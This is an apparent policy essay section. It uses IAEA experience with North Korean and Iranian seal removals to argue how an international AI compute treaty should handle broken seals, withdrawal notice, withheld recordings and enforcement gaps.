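IAEA inspectors had been in North Korea continuously since 1994 to monitor a freeze, agreed with the US, on the country's reactors and related plants. On 12 December 2002, Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras and warned that the country would otherwise act alone.

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, then urged North Korea to leave the equipment in place and proposed a meeting of experts. On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at its reactor. The next day it cut all the seals at a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December it had removed seals at its fuel and reprocessing plants. According to the IAEA, inspectors watched some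 of this. On 27 December North Korea told them to leave.

Iran also gave notice, asking the IAEA on 7 January 2006 to remove some seals at three enrichment-related sites within two days. The IAEA (2006) confirmed on 10 January that removal had begun. The seals covered centrifuge parts, manufacturing equipment and two cylinders of uranium gas. Unlike North Korea, Iran left other monitoring in place, including at the hall where it planned to run the centrifuges.

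North Korea and Iran both argued that the seals belonged to a separate arrangement. North Korea said the freeze was a matter between itself and the US. The IAEA replied that a binding safeguards agreement still applied and listed the equipment that had to stay, but North Korea ignored the list. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) records that Iran called its suspension of enrichment voluntary and not legally binding. An AI treaty should therefore state which obligation each seal serves, and which seals must remain if one part of the agreement ends.

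The penalties were slow and uncertain. The Security Council had told North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement in 1993, nine years before North Korea cut the seals. The IAEA reported Iran to the Council on 4 February 2006, less than a month after the removal of seals there began. Two days later, Iran withdrew its voluntary cooperation and asked the agency to remove all monitoring beyond the basic requirements. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, according to a UK government summary. Stronger pressure on a state can therefore reduce the access a verifier relies on.

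### Announced and hidden openings

When a state announces an opening, inspectors don't need laboratory analysis to explain it. The state will no longer accept some or all of the monitoring, and the other side has to decide how to respond before the state gains much from leaving. North Korea told inspectors it would restart its reactor within one to two months. Working accelerators could probably begin a forbidden training run within days, although a large run might take months to finish. A treaty should therefore require notice before a state leaves, and the parties should agree beforehand what they may do during the notice period.

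When inspectors discover an unreported opening, the state can call it a repair or blame a company. A duty to report weakens both excuses, because the state must explain why it did not report the opening as well as why the seal broke. It may still have an honest explanation if its own regulator did not know, so the verifier would need to investigate in stages before treating the failure to report as cheating.

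A state can also obstruct verification without opening any hardware. In Iran, the IAEA could tell from its intact seals that some machines for making centrifuge parts were not running. But Iran withheld the agency's camera recordings, so, as Crisis Group reported, the IAEA could not confirm whether production had begun elsewhere. An AI treaty should treat missing recordings much like a broken seal.

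Sometimes another country causes the breach. Israel and the US attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Five months later, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS, that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material at the affected sites, meaning it could no longer account for the material without a gap. The agency also asked Iran for a special report, according to CFJC Today. In 2026 the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but insisted that inspections could not wait (The Express Tribune, 2026).

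The same distinction would be useful for AI. If a foreign missile hit a data centre, the host government would not be to blame for the broken seals. It would still have to report which accelerators had survived and let inspectors examine them once it was safe. The model safeguards agreement allows a state to limit access in unusual circumstances, but the state must promptly work out with the IAEA how the agency can still do its job.

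### What proposals for AI agreements leave open

Proposals for AI agreements cover how to detect violations in much more detail than what should happen afterward. Scher and Thiergart set enforcement aside, although they mention flexHEG enclosures that would destroy a chip. Bernabei and colleagues suggest an international body like the IAEA to track chips and check how developers use them. They ask who the verifiers would be and how the verifiers would protect the information they collect, but not who would answer for an opened chip.

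In the working paper discussed earlier, Baker, Kulp and colleagues go further and describe a sequence of responses, from requests for clarification to a pause in computing. A treaty would still have to specify how soon a state must report a broken seal, how much notice it must give before withdrawing, and who pays when a false alarm destroys a company's chips.

Negotiating such terms could take years. Bernabei and colleagues point out that seven years passed between the first US proposals for international control of nuclear material and the speech that began serious talks on the IAEA. Governments then took three years to negotiate its statute and another year to bring it into force. Governments could write domestic rules for openings much sooner, and a treaty could later draw on the repair records and false-alarm rates collected under those rules.
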